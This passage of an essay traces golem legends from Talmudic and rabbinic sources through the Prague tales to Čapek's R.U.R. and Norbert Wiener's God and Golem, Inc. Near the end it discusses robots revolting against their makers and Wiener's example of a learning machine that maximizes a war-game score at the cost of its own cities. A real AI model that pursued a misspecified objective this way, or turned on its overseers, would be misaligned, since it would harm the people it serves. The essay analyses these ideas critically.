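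But the Talmud doesn't always require birth for parenthood. The second book of Samuel mentions five children of Michal, King Saul's daughter, although her sister Merab had borne them. The Talmud explains that Michal raised them, and concludes that scripture treats anyone who raises an orphan at home as the child's parent. Ashkenazi adds that the handiwork of the righteous counts as their offspring. A golem made by a righteous man might therefore count as his child, and so as one of the children of Israel.

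This is a serious argument, and it would have allowed a golem to count toward the quorum of ten. Ashkenazi doesn't refute it, but turns to Rabbi Zeira, who, in Ashkenazi's word, "killed" the man Rava had made. Ashkenazi reasons that if the man could have helped complete a quorum, he would have had a use, and Rabbi Zeira would not have removed him from the world. He concludes that such a man cannot be counted.

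Emden, like his father, refused to admit a golem to the quorum, according to the Jewish Virtual Library.

### Testing the inference

Ashkenazi's argument depends on Rabbi Zeira having had no good reason to destroy a useful man. But Rava's man was already useful in an ordinary way. He had just walked where Rava sent him, so he could presumably have carried water too, and Rabbi Zeira destroyed him anyway. Ashkenazi must therefore mean that a sage would spare a creature with a *religious* use but might destroy an able-bodied servant. That is possible, but he doesn't argue for it, and nothing in the Talmud suggests that Rabbi Zeira considered whether the man was useful.

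Rabbi Zeira might also have had a reason to destroy the golem that outweighed the benefit of counting it toward a quorum. In Emden's story, Ashkenazi's own ancestor Elijah destroys his golem because he thinks the universe is at risk. He would do this whether or not the golem could join in prayer, so we could not infer anything about the quorum from his act. Rabbi Zeira may have thought that a creature made by magic was dangerous or improper, in which case we cannot infer anything from his act either. He may even have had plenty of other men to pray with.

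Rava's man could not speak, and perhaps he failed to qualify for that reason rather than because someone had made him. Ashkenazi applies the result to anyone made through *Sefer Yetzirah*, which would include the man made by Jeremiah and Ben Sira. That man could lecture the two scholars on theology, so a single case of a man who could not speak is weak evidence for excluding him.

Ashkenazi worked in a tradition that treats a Talmudic sage's conduct as evidence of the law, so he was not trying to reconstruct Rabbi Zeira's psychology. He also had very few cases to choose from. His inference is a respectable way to reach a decision when the texts don't settle the question, but it explains little about what a golem is.

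### Killing without murder

Before reaching this conclusion, Ashkenazi also addresses why it was not murder for Rabbi Zeira to destroy the man, if the man was alive.

Ashkenazi bases his answer on Genesis 9:6. In most translations, anyone who sheds human blood will have their own blood shed "by a human". The Hebrew for "by a human" can also mean "in a human", and when the phrase is attached to the first half of the verse, it describes the victim as a human inside a human. In tractate Sanhedrin, the Talmud interprets this as a fetus. Ashkenazi infers that the prohibition covers only a human formed inside another. Rava's man was not, so Rabbi Zeira shed no blood in the legal sense.

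Ashkenazi grants that the verse has other interpretations. The Talmudic reading extends the law to protect a fetus, but it doesn't follow, as he claims, that the law protects nobody who was never a fetus. By that test, killing Adam would not have been murder, because God formed him from dust, without a womb. This is a problem in a tradition that models the golem on Adam. A defender could reply that God gave the law to Noah's family, long after Adam, and meant it for people born in the usual way. But then the law would not have been written with golems in mind either, and the verse would give no ruling on them.

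Ashkenazi's argument about the quorum doesn't depend on this reading, which he introduces as a concession. Even though killing the man would not be murder, he says, Rabbi Zeira would not have done it if the man had been of benefit. This gives the golem a little protection, because a righteous person should not waste it even though it has no right to life.

### Artificial persons after Ashkenazi

Modern writers tend to merge these two arguments. Jewish Journal's *Of Monsters and Minyans* has Ashkenazi reason that the creature had never been fully human because Rabbi Zeira was not considered a murderer. A 2025 column on AI and the golem in The Jewish Link, which also ran in Jewish Vues, has him reason that the golem was not truly alive because Rabbi Zeira could "kill" it. Ashkenazi makes neither argument. He derives the exemption from murder from Genesis, and uses Rabbi Zeira's act only to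 show that the man was of no use for a quorum. The column's argument is also weaker than his, because people can kill living things, so killing the man can hardly prove that he wasn't alive.

The column is exasperated in tone about the original question, because a golem "isn't a person and certainly isn't a Jew". It calls Ashkenazi's reasoning "hardly rigorous", which is fair to the inference from Rabbi Zeira but less fair to the argument about Michal, where Ashkenazi tried to show how someone without Jewish parents might belong to the community through the person who made him. The column eventually concludes that the responsum is a worthwhile attempt to think about beings who fit none of the usual categories of Jewish law.

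The Jewish Journal article quotes a commentator named Levine, who summarizes the ruling broadly. In his reading, no artificial life form can count as human life "unless and until it issues from a human womb", and the golem was "little more than a soulless brute". The first claim extends Ashkenazi's words from golems to every artificial creature, which his test probably does imply. That rule would also exclude a human child brought to term in an artificial womb. Ashkenazi had no reason to consider such a case, and few people would want to decide it this way. The second claim has no basis in the responsum, since Ashkenazi never mentions souls.

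The soulless golem has other sources, including the medieval Kabbalists and the German Romantics. When the poet Achim von Arnim printed Grimm's note in his newspaper in 1808, he placed beside it a passage about God creating man in his own image. Wälchli (2011), in *Körper ohne Seelen* ("Bodies without Souls"), argues that Arnim saw the golem as a failed attempt to copy that act. In Arnim's novella *Isabella of Egypt* (1812), a learned Jew from Poland makes a golem double of the heroine at a fair. The future emperor Charles V wants to use it to deceive a rival, but then mistakes it for Isabella himself. Wälchli points out that Arnim's theology of images is Christian, which makes his golem Christian too.

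LaGrandeur examines the golem's status through speech. Several Kabbalists held that speech was inseparable from reason, and Bahya ben Asher wrote in 1291 that Rava had given his man a soul that could move him but not the rational soul from which speech comes. LaGrandeur connects this with Aristotle, who justified slavery by claiming that some people lacked full reason. Sixteenth-century defenders of enslaving American Indians made the same claim about them. LaGrandeur suspects that such definitions suit the people who write them, because it is convenient to have a servant who is strong but not quite a person.

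This fits Grimm's mute golem, who does the housework and may not go out. It fits Ashkenazi much less well. He never mentions that Rava's man was silent, and he asks whether a golem may join in prayer, not whether someone may put it to work. More importantly, he uses a golem's origin to decide whether killing it is murder, whereas the writers LaGrandeur discusses use ability to decide status. A golem that learned to speak could in principle satisfy Bahya, but it could not satisfy Ashkenazi's reading of Genesis, because no ability it gained would change its origin.

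The homunculus, the artificial man of the alchemists, illustrates the difference clearly. Paracelsus, the sixteenth-century physician, claimed that human semen would come to life after forty days in warm horse dung, and that forty weeks of feeding on an extract of human blood would turn it into a small but complete infant. He wanted its makers to educate it until it showed intelligence. An older recipe, in a medieval book of magic called *The Book of the Cow*, used the womb of a cow or sheep. Although these creatures were made from human seed, and Paracelsus expected his to reason, Ashkenazi's test would exclude them all because none was formed inside a human being.

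*The Book of the Cow* also recommends cutting the creature open alive, so that its maker can rub its fluids on the feet and walk on water. William of Auvergne, a thirteenth-century bishop of Paris, thought it wrong to create any artificial animal just to kill it for another purpose, so he condemned the practice without first deciding whether the creature was a person.

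## The golem of Prague

### How the Maharal came to have a golem

In 1780 Yedidiah Weil, a rabbi born in Prague, argued in a sermon that golems had existed almost down to his own time. As proof he named two men who he said had made one: Elijah of Chelm, and Avigdor Kara, a Prague rabbi who died in 1439. He did not mention the Maharal. *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature* (Leiman, 2010) lists several writers who had good reason to mention the Maharal's golem and didn't. Weil's omission is the hardest for believers in that golem to explain, because he knew the city, believed in golems and was looking for examples.

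Saul Berlin, another rabbi, wrote about famous Jewish miracles in 1784. He knew a legend in which the Maharal invited Emperor Rudolf II to a party and used a divine name to bring Prague Castle down from heaven. But his example of a golem was one made by a Rabbi Naftali, and the golem's dust was supposedly still in storage.

An earlier witness, Zalman Zvi Aufhausen, defended Jews in 1615 against a convert to Christianity who had accused them of making golems by sorcery. Aufhausen replied that Jews had once made golems, using *Sefer Yetzirah* and the divine name, but had lost the ability after Talmudic times. *Golem* also means a fool, and he joked that in German lands golems came out of their mothers' bodies. Leiman grants that Aufhausen had a motive for denying the charge, but scholars in Prague had encouraged him to write, and he could hardly have said this if a golem had been walking their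 streets ten or twenty years before.

People in Prague may have told the story before 1800 without anyone writing it down, but it can't have been very well known. Leiman suggests that the golem legend passed from Kara to the Maharal at the end of the eighteenth century, when few people remembered Kara and printers were reissuing the Maharal's books after a long gap. The castle legend had also passed to the Maharal, having been printed in the seventeenth century as a story about another wonder-worker, Adam Ba'al Shem. Leiman's suggestion conflicts with Scholem's view that the golem came from Elijah of Chelm, and no known text settles the matter. Stories about both men could have contributed, since Kara lived in Prague and Elijah was said to have made a servant who became dangerous.

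The Maharal was an unlikely magician, because he was not known as a mystic in his lifetime, but he had met Emperor Rudolf. The chronicler David Gans recorded in 1592 that Rudolf received him warmly and spoke to him "face to face, as one would to a friend". Gans called their conversation "mysterious, sealed, and hidden". Rudolf also surrounded himself with astronomers, artisans and painters, and was particularly interested in Jewish mysticism. Jewish Museum Berlin's *Legendary Prague* calls the atmosphere of his reign an ideal screen for an invented legend, and the secrecy of his conversation with the Maharal gave storytellers plenty of room to invent.

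### The first printed versions

Dekel and Gurley found that Seligmann Kohn's 1834 novel, where the Maharal's golem first appears in print, also contains the earliest known versions of two other famous legends about the rabbi. In one he tricks a ghost into revealing why a plague is killing children, and in the other he fights a last contest with Death. Dekel and Gurley detect considerable ambivalence about him in all three legends. Kohn may have collected old oral tales or made up much of what he printed, and as a novelist he had reasons to do either.

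Ludwig August Frankl, a young Bohemian-born poet living in Vienna, published his version in 1836. It begins with a trunk-like lump of clay that people call "Golem", lying under the roof of the Altneuschul, the oldest synagogue in Prague. Nobody clears it away because they believe misfortune would strike the workers. The rabbi appears only afterwards, to explain the clay. Posen Library's *Ancestral Tales and Legends* gives the opening in English.

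In 1837 the novelist Berthold Auerbach included a similar story in a book about the philosopher Spinoza. Unlike Frankl's, Auerbach's version includes a reason why the congregation of the Altneuschul sang Psalm 92, the psalm for the Sabbath, twice in a row on Friday evenings. In the story, the rabbi had to break off the service after the psalm to deal with his golem, and the congregation started the psalm again when he returned. Hasidic storytellers took up this version, and Leiman traces it to Yiddish and Hebrew printings of 1890 and 1903.

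A good part of these early stories' purpose was to explain things a visitor to Prague could see or hear, a heap of clay and an odd custom. Wikipedia's *Golem* links the early German-language versions to a movement among Jewish writers to collect their folklore when German writers were collecting theirs.

The plot was not yet fixed in the 1840s. In a ballad in the periodical *Sulamith*, the Maharal makes a golem to find the cause of a plague in the ghetto, which turns out to be the sins of an adulteress. The golem's role is much like that of the ghost in Kohn's novel. For a day or so in 2011, the ballad was thought to date from 1834. Then a scholar pointed out that the volume describes events of 1838, 1840 and 1841, and *The real new earliest known source in print for the Golem* (2011) changed the date to 1843. Two years after the ballad, the Danish writer Meïr Goldschmidt included a golem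 tale in his novel *A Jew*. Gurley, who was working on the novel, recalls in *The Accidental Golem Hunters* (2017) that the tale seemed unlike any version he had read.

### The forgotten Sabbath

Leopold Weisel's version of the legend appeared in 1847 in *Sippurim* ("Stories"), a German-language collection of Jewish tales that Wolf Pascheles published in Prague. The University of Oregon's *A folklore legend about power and its limits*, an account of Dekel and Gurley's research, describes it as the standard telling for the next sixty years.

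Weisel starts with the advantages of a clay servant, which needs no food, drink or wages, never tires, and doesn't answer back when scolded. The Maharal has his servant chop wood, carry water and sweep the streets all week. Before each Sabbath he takes out the shem, because the servant must rest that day.

One Friday he forgets. The servant flies into a rage, tears down houses, throws rocks and pulls up trees. People run to tell the rabbi. The Sabbath is about to begin, and Jewish law forbids work on it, including undoing a golem. But the Altneuschul, whose timing the rest of Prague's Jews follow, has not yet formally brought in the Sabbath, so he can still act. He hurries to the golem and tears the shem out of its mouth, and the clay falls in a heap. He is so frightened that he never makes another. Weisel adds that pieces of the golem are still in the synagogue attic.

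The only change in this story is that the rabbi misses a routine he had always kept. Nobody gives the golem a bad order. It has done the same chores for weeks or years without trouble, and it hasn't grown, as the golem of Chelm did.

Weisel doesn't explain the golem's rage. Perhaps a golem needs to be stopped once a week for maintenance, or perhaps it resents losing its day of rest, which the Ten Commandments extend to servants and even animals. The rabbi removes the shem for a religious reason, so that his servant will not work on the Sabbath, and nothing suggests that he sees this as a safety measure. If he didn't know that it also kept the city safe, he could more easily forget to do it.

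The deadline is also slightly artificial. Jewish law allows people to break the Sabbath to save a life, and a golem throwing rocks in a crowded street would seem to put lives at risk. Weisel set this exception aside because his story needed the time pressure.

The emergency ends easily for a golem story. The rabbi can still reach the shem, removing it still stops the golem, and he is unhurt. In Gurley's summary for the University of Oregon, the rabbi has to pacify and trick the golem before he can take the shem. That detail fits better with the tales in which a rabbi orders the golem to take off his boots. In a milder version reported in Wikipedia's *Golem*, the rabbi forgets to remove the shem and fears only that the golem will desecrate the Sabbath.

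Gurley reads the legend as a community's warning about one man with too much power. By using God's name to animate clay, the rabbi imitates divine creation, which Gurley calls an unforgivable overreach. Weisel's ending partly supports this reading, since the rabbi gives up making golems. But his only punishment is a bad fright, he keeps his post and his reputation, and Weisel seems at least as interested in how useful the servant was. The warning in Weisel's text is narrower than Gurley's: owning such a servant is dangerous, even for a man who knows how to stop it.

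### Peretz's golem does too well

Y. L. Peretz, one of the founders of modern Yiddish literature, gave the golem an enemy in his story "The Golem", which the Jewish Museum Berlin's *Golem* dates to 1890 and the Jewish Review of Books to 1893. Marauders are about to murder everyone in the Prague ghetto when the Maharal puts aside his Talmud, goes out into the street and makes a man from the first suitable mound of clay.

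The golem goes out, kills the attackers and keeps killing. The Jews feel no pity for the dead, but they beg the rabbi to stop the golem because otherwise no Gentiles will be left to heat their ovens and take down their lamps on the Sabbath, when Jews may not do these things themselves. The rabbi stops the golem, and it ends up in the synagogue attic under cobwebs. In Peretz's last lines it is still there, but nobody remembers the name that would wake it.

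This golem works as the rabbi intended, and it would have gone on until no enemy was left. Its owners stop it for a reason so petty that Peretz must be mocking them. The Jewish Review of Books reads the story as a satire on Jews who had settled for powerlessness, with the golem in the attic standing for a strength they had put away. Peretz seems to regret that the golem is asleep, so reading the story as a warning about dangerous servants gets its point backwards.

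The Jewish Museum Berlin's summary attributes to Peretz details that come from Weisel's version, in which the golem smashes buildings, throws boulders and uproots trees until the frightened rabbi vows never to make another.

### Rosenberg's invented manuscript

Peretz's golem was a joke with a serious point, but Yudl Rosenberg made the golem a hero in *The Wondrous Deeds of the Maharal*. Most accounts date the book to 1909, though Posen Library's *Yudl Rosenberg* dates the Hebrew edition to 1904 and only a Yiddish reworking to 1909. Rosenberg later moved from Warsaw to Canada and translated the Zohar, the main work of Kabbalah, into Hebrew.

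Rosenberg invented both the old manuscript that he credited to the Maharal's son-in-law, Isaac Katz, and the library in Metz that it supposedly came from. The book even includes a bill of sale, listed first in the contents of the English translation, *Niflaʼot Maharal* (2007). Leviant, the translator, says Rosenberg disguised the book's origin because pious readers in Warsaw thought fiction frivolous, and because a book by a relative of the Maharal would sell better than one by an unknown Warsaw rabbi.

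The National Library of Israel's *Sherlock Holmes and the High Priest's Breastplate* suggests that the man who supplied the manuscripts may have deceived Rosenberg with a made-up story of their discovery. It finds another possibility more intriguing, that Rosenberg was a gifted storyteller who wanted a convincing frame. The second explanation seems stronger. The Posen Library notes that he presented several works of fiction as rediscovered manuscripts, and one of them, a later adventure of the Maharal, closely follows a story by Arthur Conan Doyle.

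The deception was still working in 2009, when a respected rabbinic journal printed a list of "proofs" that the golem had existed. One was a letter dated 1583, in which the Maharal describes how Heaven told him to make a golem. The letter is a twentieth-century forgery based on Rosenberg's book. Other Orthodox Jews have objected. *More on story fabrication* reports that a Rabbi Eshkoli wanted nobody to circulate the book without a clear statement that it is fiction.

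### The golem against the blood libel

Rosenberg's subject is the blood libel, which usually held that Jews killed Christian children to use their blood in Passover bread. Poland alone had 81 recorded cases between 1547 and 1787, and people were still making the accusation in Rosenberg's time. A court in Bohemia convicted a Jewish man, Leopold Hilsner, of murder in 1899 after a campaign of such accusations. In 1911, two years after the date usually given for Rosenberg's book, the Russian authorities arrested Mendel Beilis in Kyiv on the same charge.

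In the book, a priest named Thaddeus keeps trying to frame the Jews of Prague. The Maharal makes a golem, names him Yossele, and passes him off as a mute servant. In the weeks around Passover, Yossele patrols the streets at night dressed as a Christian porter, looking for anyone smuggling a body into the Jewish quarter. In one of the best-known episodes, the Maharal solves the mystery of a missing corpse and sends Yossele to bring the police to the right cemetery. The National Library of Israel's *Elementary, My Dear Golem* classes the book as early detective fiction in Hebrew, with the rabbi as the detective and the golem as his loyal sidekick.

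Rosenberg's golem does little fighting, and Leiman points out that he never kills anyone, Jew or Christian. Individual criminals are behind the plots, and Christian courts punish them once the Maharal has the evidence. Killing the accuser would only have made a blood libel more believable to the court and the crowd. The golem is useful because he is strong, discreet and completely reliable, and can go where a Jew would be in danger.

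None of this has any basis in the Maharal's life. Leiman writes that nobody has found "a shred of evidence", in the Maharal's own writings or anyone else's, linking him with the defeat of a blood libel.

Chayim Bloch's German adaptation brought the story to readers who knew neither Hebrew nor Yiddish. It ran in a Viennese Jewish weekly in 1917 and was published as a book in 1920, and Bloch kept up the pretense that the tales were old. Davidowicz's (2026) study of the golem in film, *Körper aus Staub, Blick aus Licht* ("Body of Dust, Gaze of Light"), quotes the speech the Maharal makes to his new servant on the way home. The golem's task is to protect the Jews from persecution. He must always obey the rabbi's orders, even if that means going through fire and water, off a roof or to the bottom of the sea.

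The speech states a purpose and then demands complete obedience, and the two could conflict. A golem that obeyed an order to jump off a roof might not be able to protect anyone afterwards. Bloch doesn't see a problem, because in his book only a saint gives the important orders.

### How Rosenberg's story ends

Rosenberg's golem never runs amok. Late in the book, the emperor forbids any further trials on the blood libel. After a Passover without an accusation, the Maharal tells his son-in-law and a pupil, who helped him make Yossele, that they no longer need the golem. He sends Yossele to sleep in the attic of the Altneuschul. In the night the three men walk around him and carry out the ritual of his creation in reverse, and he turns back to clay. They cover him with old prayer shawls and worn-out pages of holy books, and let people believe he has left the city. The Maharal then forbids everyone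 to go up to the attic.

In Rosenberg's version, the Maharal unmakes the golem because its task is done. Schäfer follows this version when he writes that the golem turned back to dust "after its work was done". Rosenberg based the unmaking on the medieval method, with its reversed letters and circling, rather than on the slip of parchment that Weisel had made famous. The Maharal unmakes the golem with two colleagues beside him, at a time he has chosen, while it is still perfectly obedient.

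The reason given for the golem's retirement is the least historical part of the book. The blood libel became less frequent in the Habsburg lands after the sixteenth century, but it did not disappear, and much of it shifted to eastern Europe. Rosenberg's readers lived there and knew the golem's task was not finished. The Prague journalist Egon Erwin Kisch, who claimed descent from the Maharal, wrote in 1938, "We could use a golem like that when the Nazis attack us."

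There are also legends about the forbidden attic. In one, Ezekiel Landau, an eighteenth-century successor of the Maharal, fasts, bathes, puts on his prayer shawl and climbs the stairs, then comes straight down, trembling. Yosef Yitzchak Schneersohn, the leader of the Chabad Hasidim, did visit the attic in the twentieth century, but accounts differ on what he saw there. In one, he refused to say. In another, from his daughter, he saw the form of a man, wrapped up and lying on its side. Neither the builders who renovated the attic in 1883 nor a film crew in 1984 found a golem.

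### Water for Passover

Rosenberg broke up his detective plots with comic chapters in which the golem takes an order too literally. In the best known, the Maharal has told his wife not to use Yossele for housework, because he made the golem for a holy purpose. On the eve of Passover she is short of help and decides that preparing for the festival is holy enough. She tells Yossele to fill the water barrels and leaves him alone. He keeps pouring after they are full, since nobody has told him to stop, and water runs through the house until the Maharal steps in, amused, and congratulates his wife on her water carrier.

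In another chapter, the Maharal sends Yossele to catch fish for the New Year. When Yossele is away a long time, a messenger goes to fetch him. Yossele signals that his sack is not full yet, but the messenger replies that the rabbi wants him home at once, even if he has no fish. Yossele empties the sack into the river and comes home.

These two mistakes differ a little. The order about the water was incomplete because the rabbi's wife didn't say when to stop. The message about the fish was complete, and any human servant would have understood that he could come without fish if he had to, but Yossele thought it meant he should come without fish.

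Both chapters end in minor household mishaps, a wet floor in one and a missing dinner in the other. The Forward's *A Lost Original Springs Up Anew* counts domestic comedy among the genres that Rosenberg borrowed from the European novel, and the label fits. He never hints that a literal-minded golem might do something terrible on a mission, although the same habits would make it dangerous there. On serious business the Maharal gives the orders himself, and the golem carries them out correctly. If the water story has a moral, it is that a thing made for a holy purpose should not do chores, which reverses the older legends, where the golem's whole job was chores.

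The flood is familiar from Goethe's 1797 poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". An apprentice, alone in the house, enchants a broom to carry water for him. It brings more and more, and he can't remember the word that stops it. He splits it with an axe, but both halves keep carrying water until the sorcerer returns and sends the broom back to its corner.

Schäfer calls Goethe's poem a direct descendant of the story in which the rabbi's wife misuses the golem. This is very hard to accept, because the flood she causes appears in an early twentieth-century book, more than a hundred years after the poem, and the golem tales printed before 1797 include housework but no flood. The plot is also much older than either story. The Greek satirist Lucian told it in the second century, with a pestle that fetches water for an Egyptian magician's companion.

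Goethe's story of the sorcerer's apprentice probably influenced the Prague legend, rather than the reverse. In 1847 Weisel compared the rabbi's predicament during the rampage with that of Goethe's apprentice, and from then on readers of the standard version of the legend encountered the two stories together. Rosenberg also read widely in secular literature, apparently in Russian translation, and he borrowed from Conan Doyle. There is no direct proof that he had Goethe in mind, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if he hadn't known the story.

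He did change the cause of the trouble. Goethe's apprentice tells the broom to stop but can't control it, because he lacks the magic word. The rabbi's wife forgets to mention a limit and walks away, and the Maharal ends the trouble with an ordinary order. The comparison works less well for Weisel's golem, which pulls up trees rather than overdoing a chore.

### From golem to robot

Later storytellers have combined the versions. In The Story Museum's *Oral tradition Jewish story from Eastern Europe*, a golem defends the Jews of Prague until Rabbi Loew forgets to deactivate it one Sabbath and it destroys everything in its path. This version takes its hero from Rosenberg and its accident from Weisel. It is probably the one most people know, but it gives the impression that the golem became dangerous because it was a weapon. In the older texts, the golem that wrecks the street had the job of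 sweeping it, and Rosenberg's golem, which was made to face the enemies of the Jews, does nothing worse than flood a house.

None of these golems wants to be free. Another work from Prague, Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), popularized the idea of artificial workers that deliberately turn on their masters. It also introduced the word "robot". Čapek denied modeling his robots on the golem, though many readers have seen the resemblance.

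In Čapek's version, a company makes the robots by the thousand and sells them all over the world, so no single master knows them or could unmake them. The robots come to see themselves as better than the people they work for. They organize a revolt and kill every human being but one. The humans have no equivalent of the slip of parchment that Weisel's rabbi could pull from the golem's mouth to stop it.

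## Norbert Wiener's God and Golem, Inc.

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) put the golem in the title of *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book about computers. He based it on lectures he gave at Yale and a seminar near Paris, both in 1962. According to The Marginalian (2019), the book won him a posthumous National Book Award.

Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Its central idea is feedback. Collet (2008), in *Du Golem de Prague à celui de Rehovot* ("From the Golem of Prague to That of Rehovot"), gives the example of an electric heater with a thermostat that switches it off when the room is warm and on again when the room cools. Collet also writes that Wiener learned at fifteen that he was Jewish, which his parents had hidden from him. Wiener compared himself to the statue that Pygmalion carved, with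 his domineering father as the sculptor. Collet suspects the golem never occurred to him as a comparison because his upbringing had cut him off from Jewish tradition.

The book covers three subjects where Wiener thought cybernetics touched on religion: machines that learn, machines that reproduce, and the joint work of people and machines. He declines to start from God's omnipotence or omniscience, which he considers expressions of reverence rather than exact claims. He admits that forcing religion into an engineer's terms distorts it somewhat, and compares his method to an anatomist's knife.

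### A creator who loses to his creature

In the Book of Job and Milton's *Paradise Lost*, the Devil contends with God for human souls. Orthodox Jews and Christians hold that God made the Devil. Wiener points out that if God is all-powerful, the contest is a sham, and the Devil, supposedly a master of subtlety, is a fool to enter it. But if the contest is real, God might lose to something he made. Wiener asks whether any creator, even a limited one, can play a serious game against his own creature.

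Wiener took as his case a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM. The program scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score. The score is a weighted sum of things that usually matter in checkers, such as the number of squares a player commands, the mobility of the pieces and the number of pieces left. In his example, Wiener gives these weights of 9, 4 and 4, but says they might as well have been 10, 3 and 2. Suppose one move gains a unit of command, while another gains a unit of mobility and two pieces. With the first set of weights, the moves score 9 and 12, so the machine plays the second. With the other set, they score 10 and 7, so it plays the first.

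A program with fixed weights has what Wiener calls a rigid personality, so a trick that beats it once will always beat it. Samuel's program also examined past games and shifted its weights toward those that went with winning. Wiener calls such a machine a *learning machine* because it changes its own behavior to score better on a given measure of success.

Wiener (1960) reports in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the man who wrote it. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he adds that Samuel was no expert and won again after some instruction. The journalist Gilbert Burck, however, wrote in *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an October Fortune article, that Samuel's program "now consistently beats him". Perhaps Samuel had improved it in the meantime.

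The Maharal held in his commentary on the Talmud that nobody can create his own equal, but Samuel created a program that was, at least for a while, better than he was at checkers. This doesn't settle much about God, because Wiener says that an omniscient player would know the complete theory of checkers and find the game trivial. A believer in omniscience can therefore accept everything Wiener says about Samuel without changing that belief.

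Samuel could no longer predict his program's moves or beat it, but he could still switch it off or rewrite it. Wiener's statement in the 1960 article that these machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers can also make Samuel's loss sound greater than it was. A maker who can't predict a machine loses control of it only if he needs the prediction to know when to step in, and Wiener's better arguments are about cases like that.

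### Machines that copy themselves

Wiener wanted to show that machines could make other machines in their own image, as God made man and people make other people, so he first had to define a machine's image. He distinguishes a *pictorial* image, which looks like the original, from an *operative* image, which does what the original does. Pygmalion's statue was only a pictorial image of the woman he wanted until the gods brought it to life. In these terms, the man whom Rava made in the Talmud was a good pictorial image of a human being but an incomplete operative one, since he could walk but could not answer when spoken to.

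Wiener defines a machine as anything that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones. To copy a machine, he starts with it as a "black box", whose insides nobody can see, and a stock of "white boxes", simple circuits that the engineer understands completely. He feeds the same random electrical noise into all of them. Given enough time, random noise will come close to any possible input, so a machine's response to noise contains its response to every other input.

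Call the black box's output *B* and the outputs of the white boxes *W*₁, *W*₂ and so on. Wiener picks white boxes for which the product of any two different outputs averages zero over time, and the square of each output averages one. He can then write the black box as a sum:

*B* = *a*₁*W*₁ + *a*₂*W*₂ + *a*₃*W*₃ + …

Multiplying *B* by *W*₁ and averaging over time leaves only *a*₁. The apparatus sets a dial to that value, finds the other values in the same way, and adds the white boxes in those proportions. The combination behaves like the black box, as closely as the number of white boxes allows. Later copies inherit small copying errors, so the machines have both variation and heredity, which Wiener considers enough for a kind of natural selection.

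Wiener calls this an existence proof and doesn't claim that living things reproduce in the same way. Even so, "reproduce" overstates what the black box does, because it only responds to noise, and an engineer has to supply the white boxes and the measuring equipment. Wiener fairly replies that a gene also needs a suitable medium to multiply, but nobody has to build the gene's apparatus for it.

### How little the golem does

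Apart from the title, Wiener mentions the golem in only two sentences.

The first is in a passage about sorcery. Wiener imagines a scholar who claimed, two hundred years earlier, to make machines that could learn or reproduce. The Inquisition would have condemned him unless he could persuade some great patron that he could turn base metals into gold. Wiener's example is Rabbi Loew of Prague, who had won over Emperor Rudolf and "claimed that his incantations blew breath of life into the Golem of clay". Wiener adds that a modern inventor could cast black spells until doomsday, as long as a computer company found his magic useful.

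The passage presents the golem as an invention with a powerful backer. This is probably the best clue to the "Inc." in the title, which Wiener never explains. The passage is poor history, because the Maharal never claimed to have made a golem.

The second sentence comes on the last page, where Wiener calls the machine the "modern counterpart of the Golem of the Rabbi of Prague". He adds that he has already said so, but he doesn't make the comparison anywhere earlier in the book. He completely rewrote his lectures for publication, so he may have been remembering a line he had cut.

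Wiener leaves out the Prague story, with no mention of the golem's chores, the shem in its mouth, the forgotten Sabbath or the rampage. Collet supplies a version for him, in which the Maharal gives the golem apparently clear orders that do good for a time, until the golem, lacking free will, cannot adapt to new situations. This version recasts Wiener's argument about machines as a legend. In Weisel's version, the rabbi gives no bad order. Rosenberg's golem, which keeps pouring water because nobody told it to stop, would have fit Wiener's argument well, but Wiener took his flood story from Goethe.

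The golem matters to Wiener mainly as something a person creates. He describes his subject as creative activity "from God to the machine", and the golem belongs between the two, as a human work modeled on God's. The blog post *Cybernetics (God and Golem)* (Jewish Philosophy Place, 2012) describes the book as an attack on the scientific taboo against discussing machines and living things together. That description fits the first half well, where Wiener defends people who make lifelike machines against the old charge of sorcery. In this he is closer to the medieval Kabbalists, who asked how far human creation could go, than to the storytellers of Prague.

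Wiener does think there is a modern form of sorcery, which he defines by its purpose. He compares it to the Black Mass, in which a renegade priest uses consecrated bread, which believers regard as truly holy, for his own ends. He also mentions Simon Magus, who tried to buy miraculous powers from Saint Peter. For Wiener, the equivalent sin is to use automation merely for personal profit or to unleash nuclear war.

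### The wish for £200

For fifteen years, Wiener had been using other tales to warn about machines. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* describes a draft he wrote for The New York Times in 1949, which referred to genies in bottles and "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs. The 1960 article uses the same tales and doesn't mention a golem.

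In the book, Wiener retells three stories to show that magic is "singularly literal-minded". In a tale from the *Thousand and One Nights*, a fisherman frees a jinni from a jar, and the jinni says he will kill the fisherman. The fisherman flatters him into climbing back inside to show that he fits. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the apprentice loses control of a broom. In "The Monkey's Paw", an old couple wish for £200.

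Only the last story really supports his description. The jinni has already decided to kill whoever frees him, and the fisherman hasn't made a wish for him to misread. The broom fetches water as the boy wants, but he can't make it stop. A hostile creature, a missing stop command and a badly stated wish need different remedies, and Wiener doesn't distinguish between them.

The wish for £200 is nevertheless a good example of a *misspecified goal*, an objective that leaves out something its maker cares about. The father wants £200 in an otherwise unchanged world, but he asks only for the money. An inheritance or the repayment of an old debt would satisfy the wish. In the story, his son dies in a factory accident, and the company sends the parents £200 in consolation. That outcome fits the words of the wish equally well, so anything that chose by the words alone would have no reason to spare the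 son.

The parents then use a second wish to ask for their son back. This wish is also incomplete. Something knocks at the door in the night, and they know that it is their son but "not in the flesh". They use the third wish to send it away. They can correct what the paw does only by making another wish, the same unreliable method that caused the trouble.

The story has a weakness as an argument about machines. A holy man enchanted the paw to prove the folly of defying fate, so it seems to grant wishes in the cruelest way. A machine has no such purpose. If it is designed to get the money without regard for the son's safety, it will harm him only when that is a convenient way to get the money, and there are usually easier ways.

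In Wiener's next example, which doesn't depend on malice, an army programs a learning machine to win a war game under some conventional definition of victory. The machine will pursue victory even if this exterminates its own side, unless the definition includes survival. Suppose the score is the number of enemy missile sites destroyed. One plan destroys 90 sites and keeps the home cities safe, and another destroys 95 and loses every city. The machine chooses the second plan because it destroys more sites and the score doesn't count cities. It could sacrifice anything else the programmers left out of the score for the same reason.

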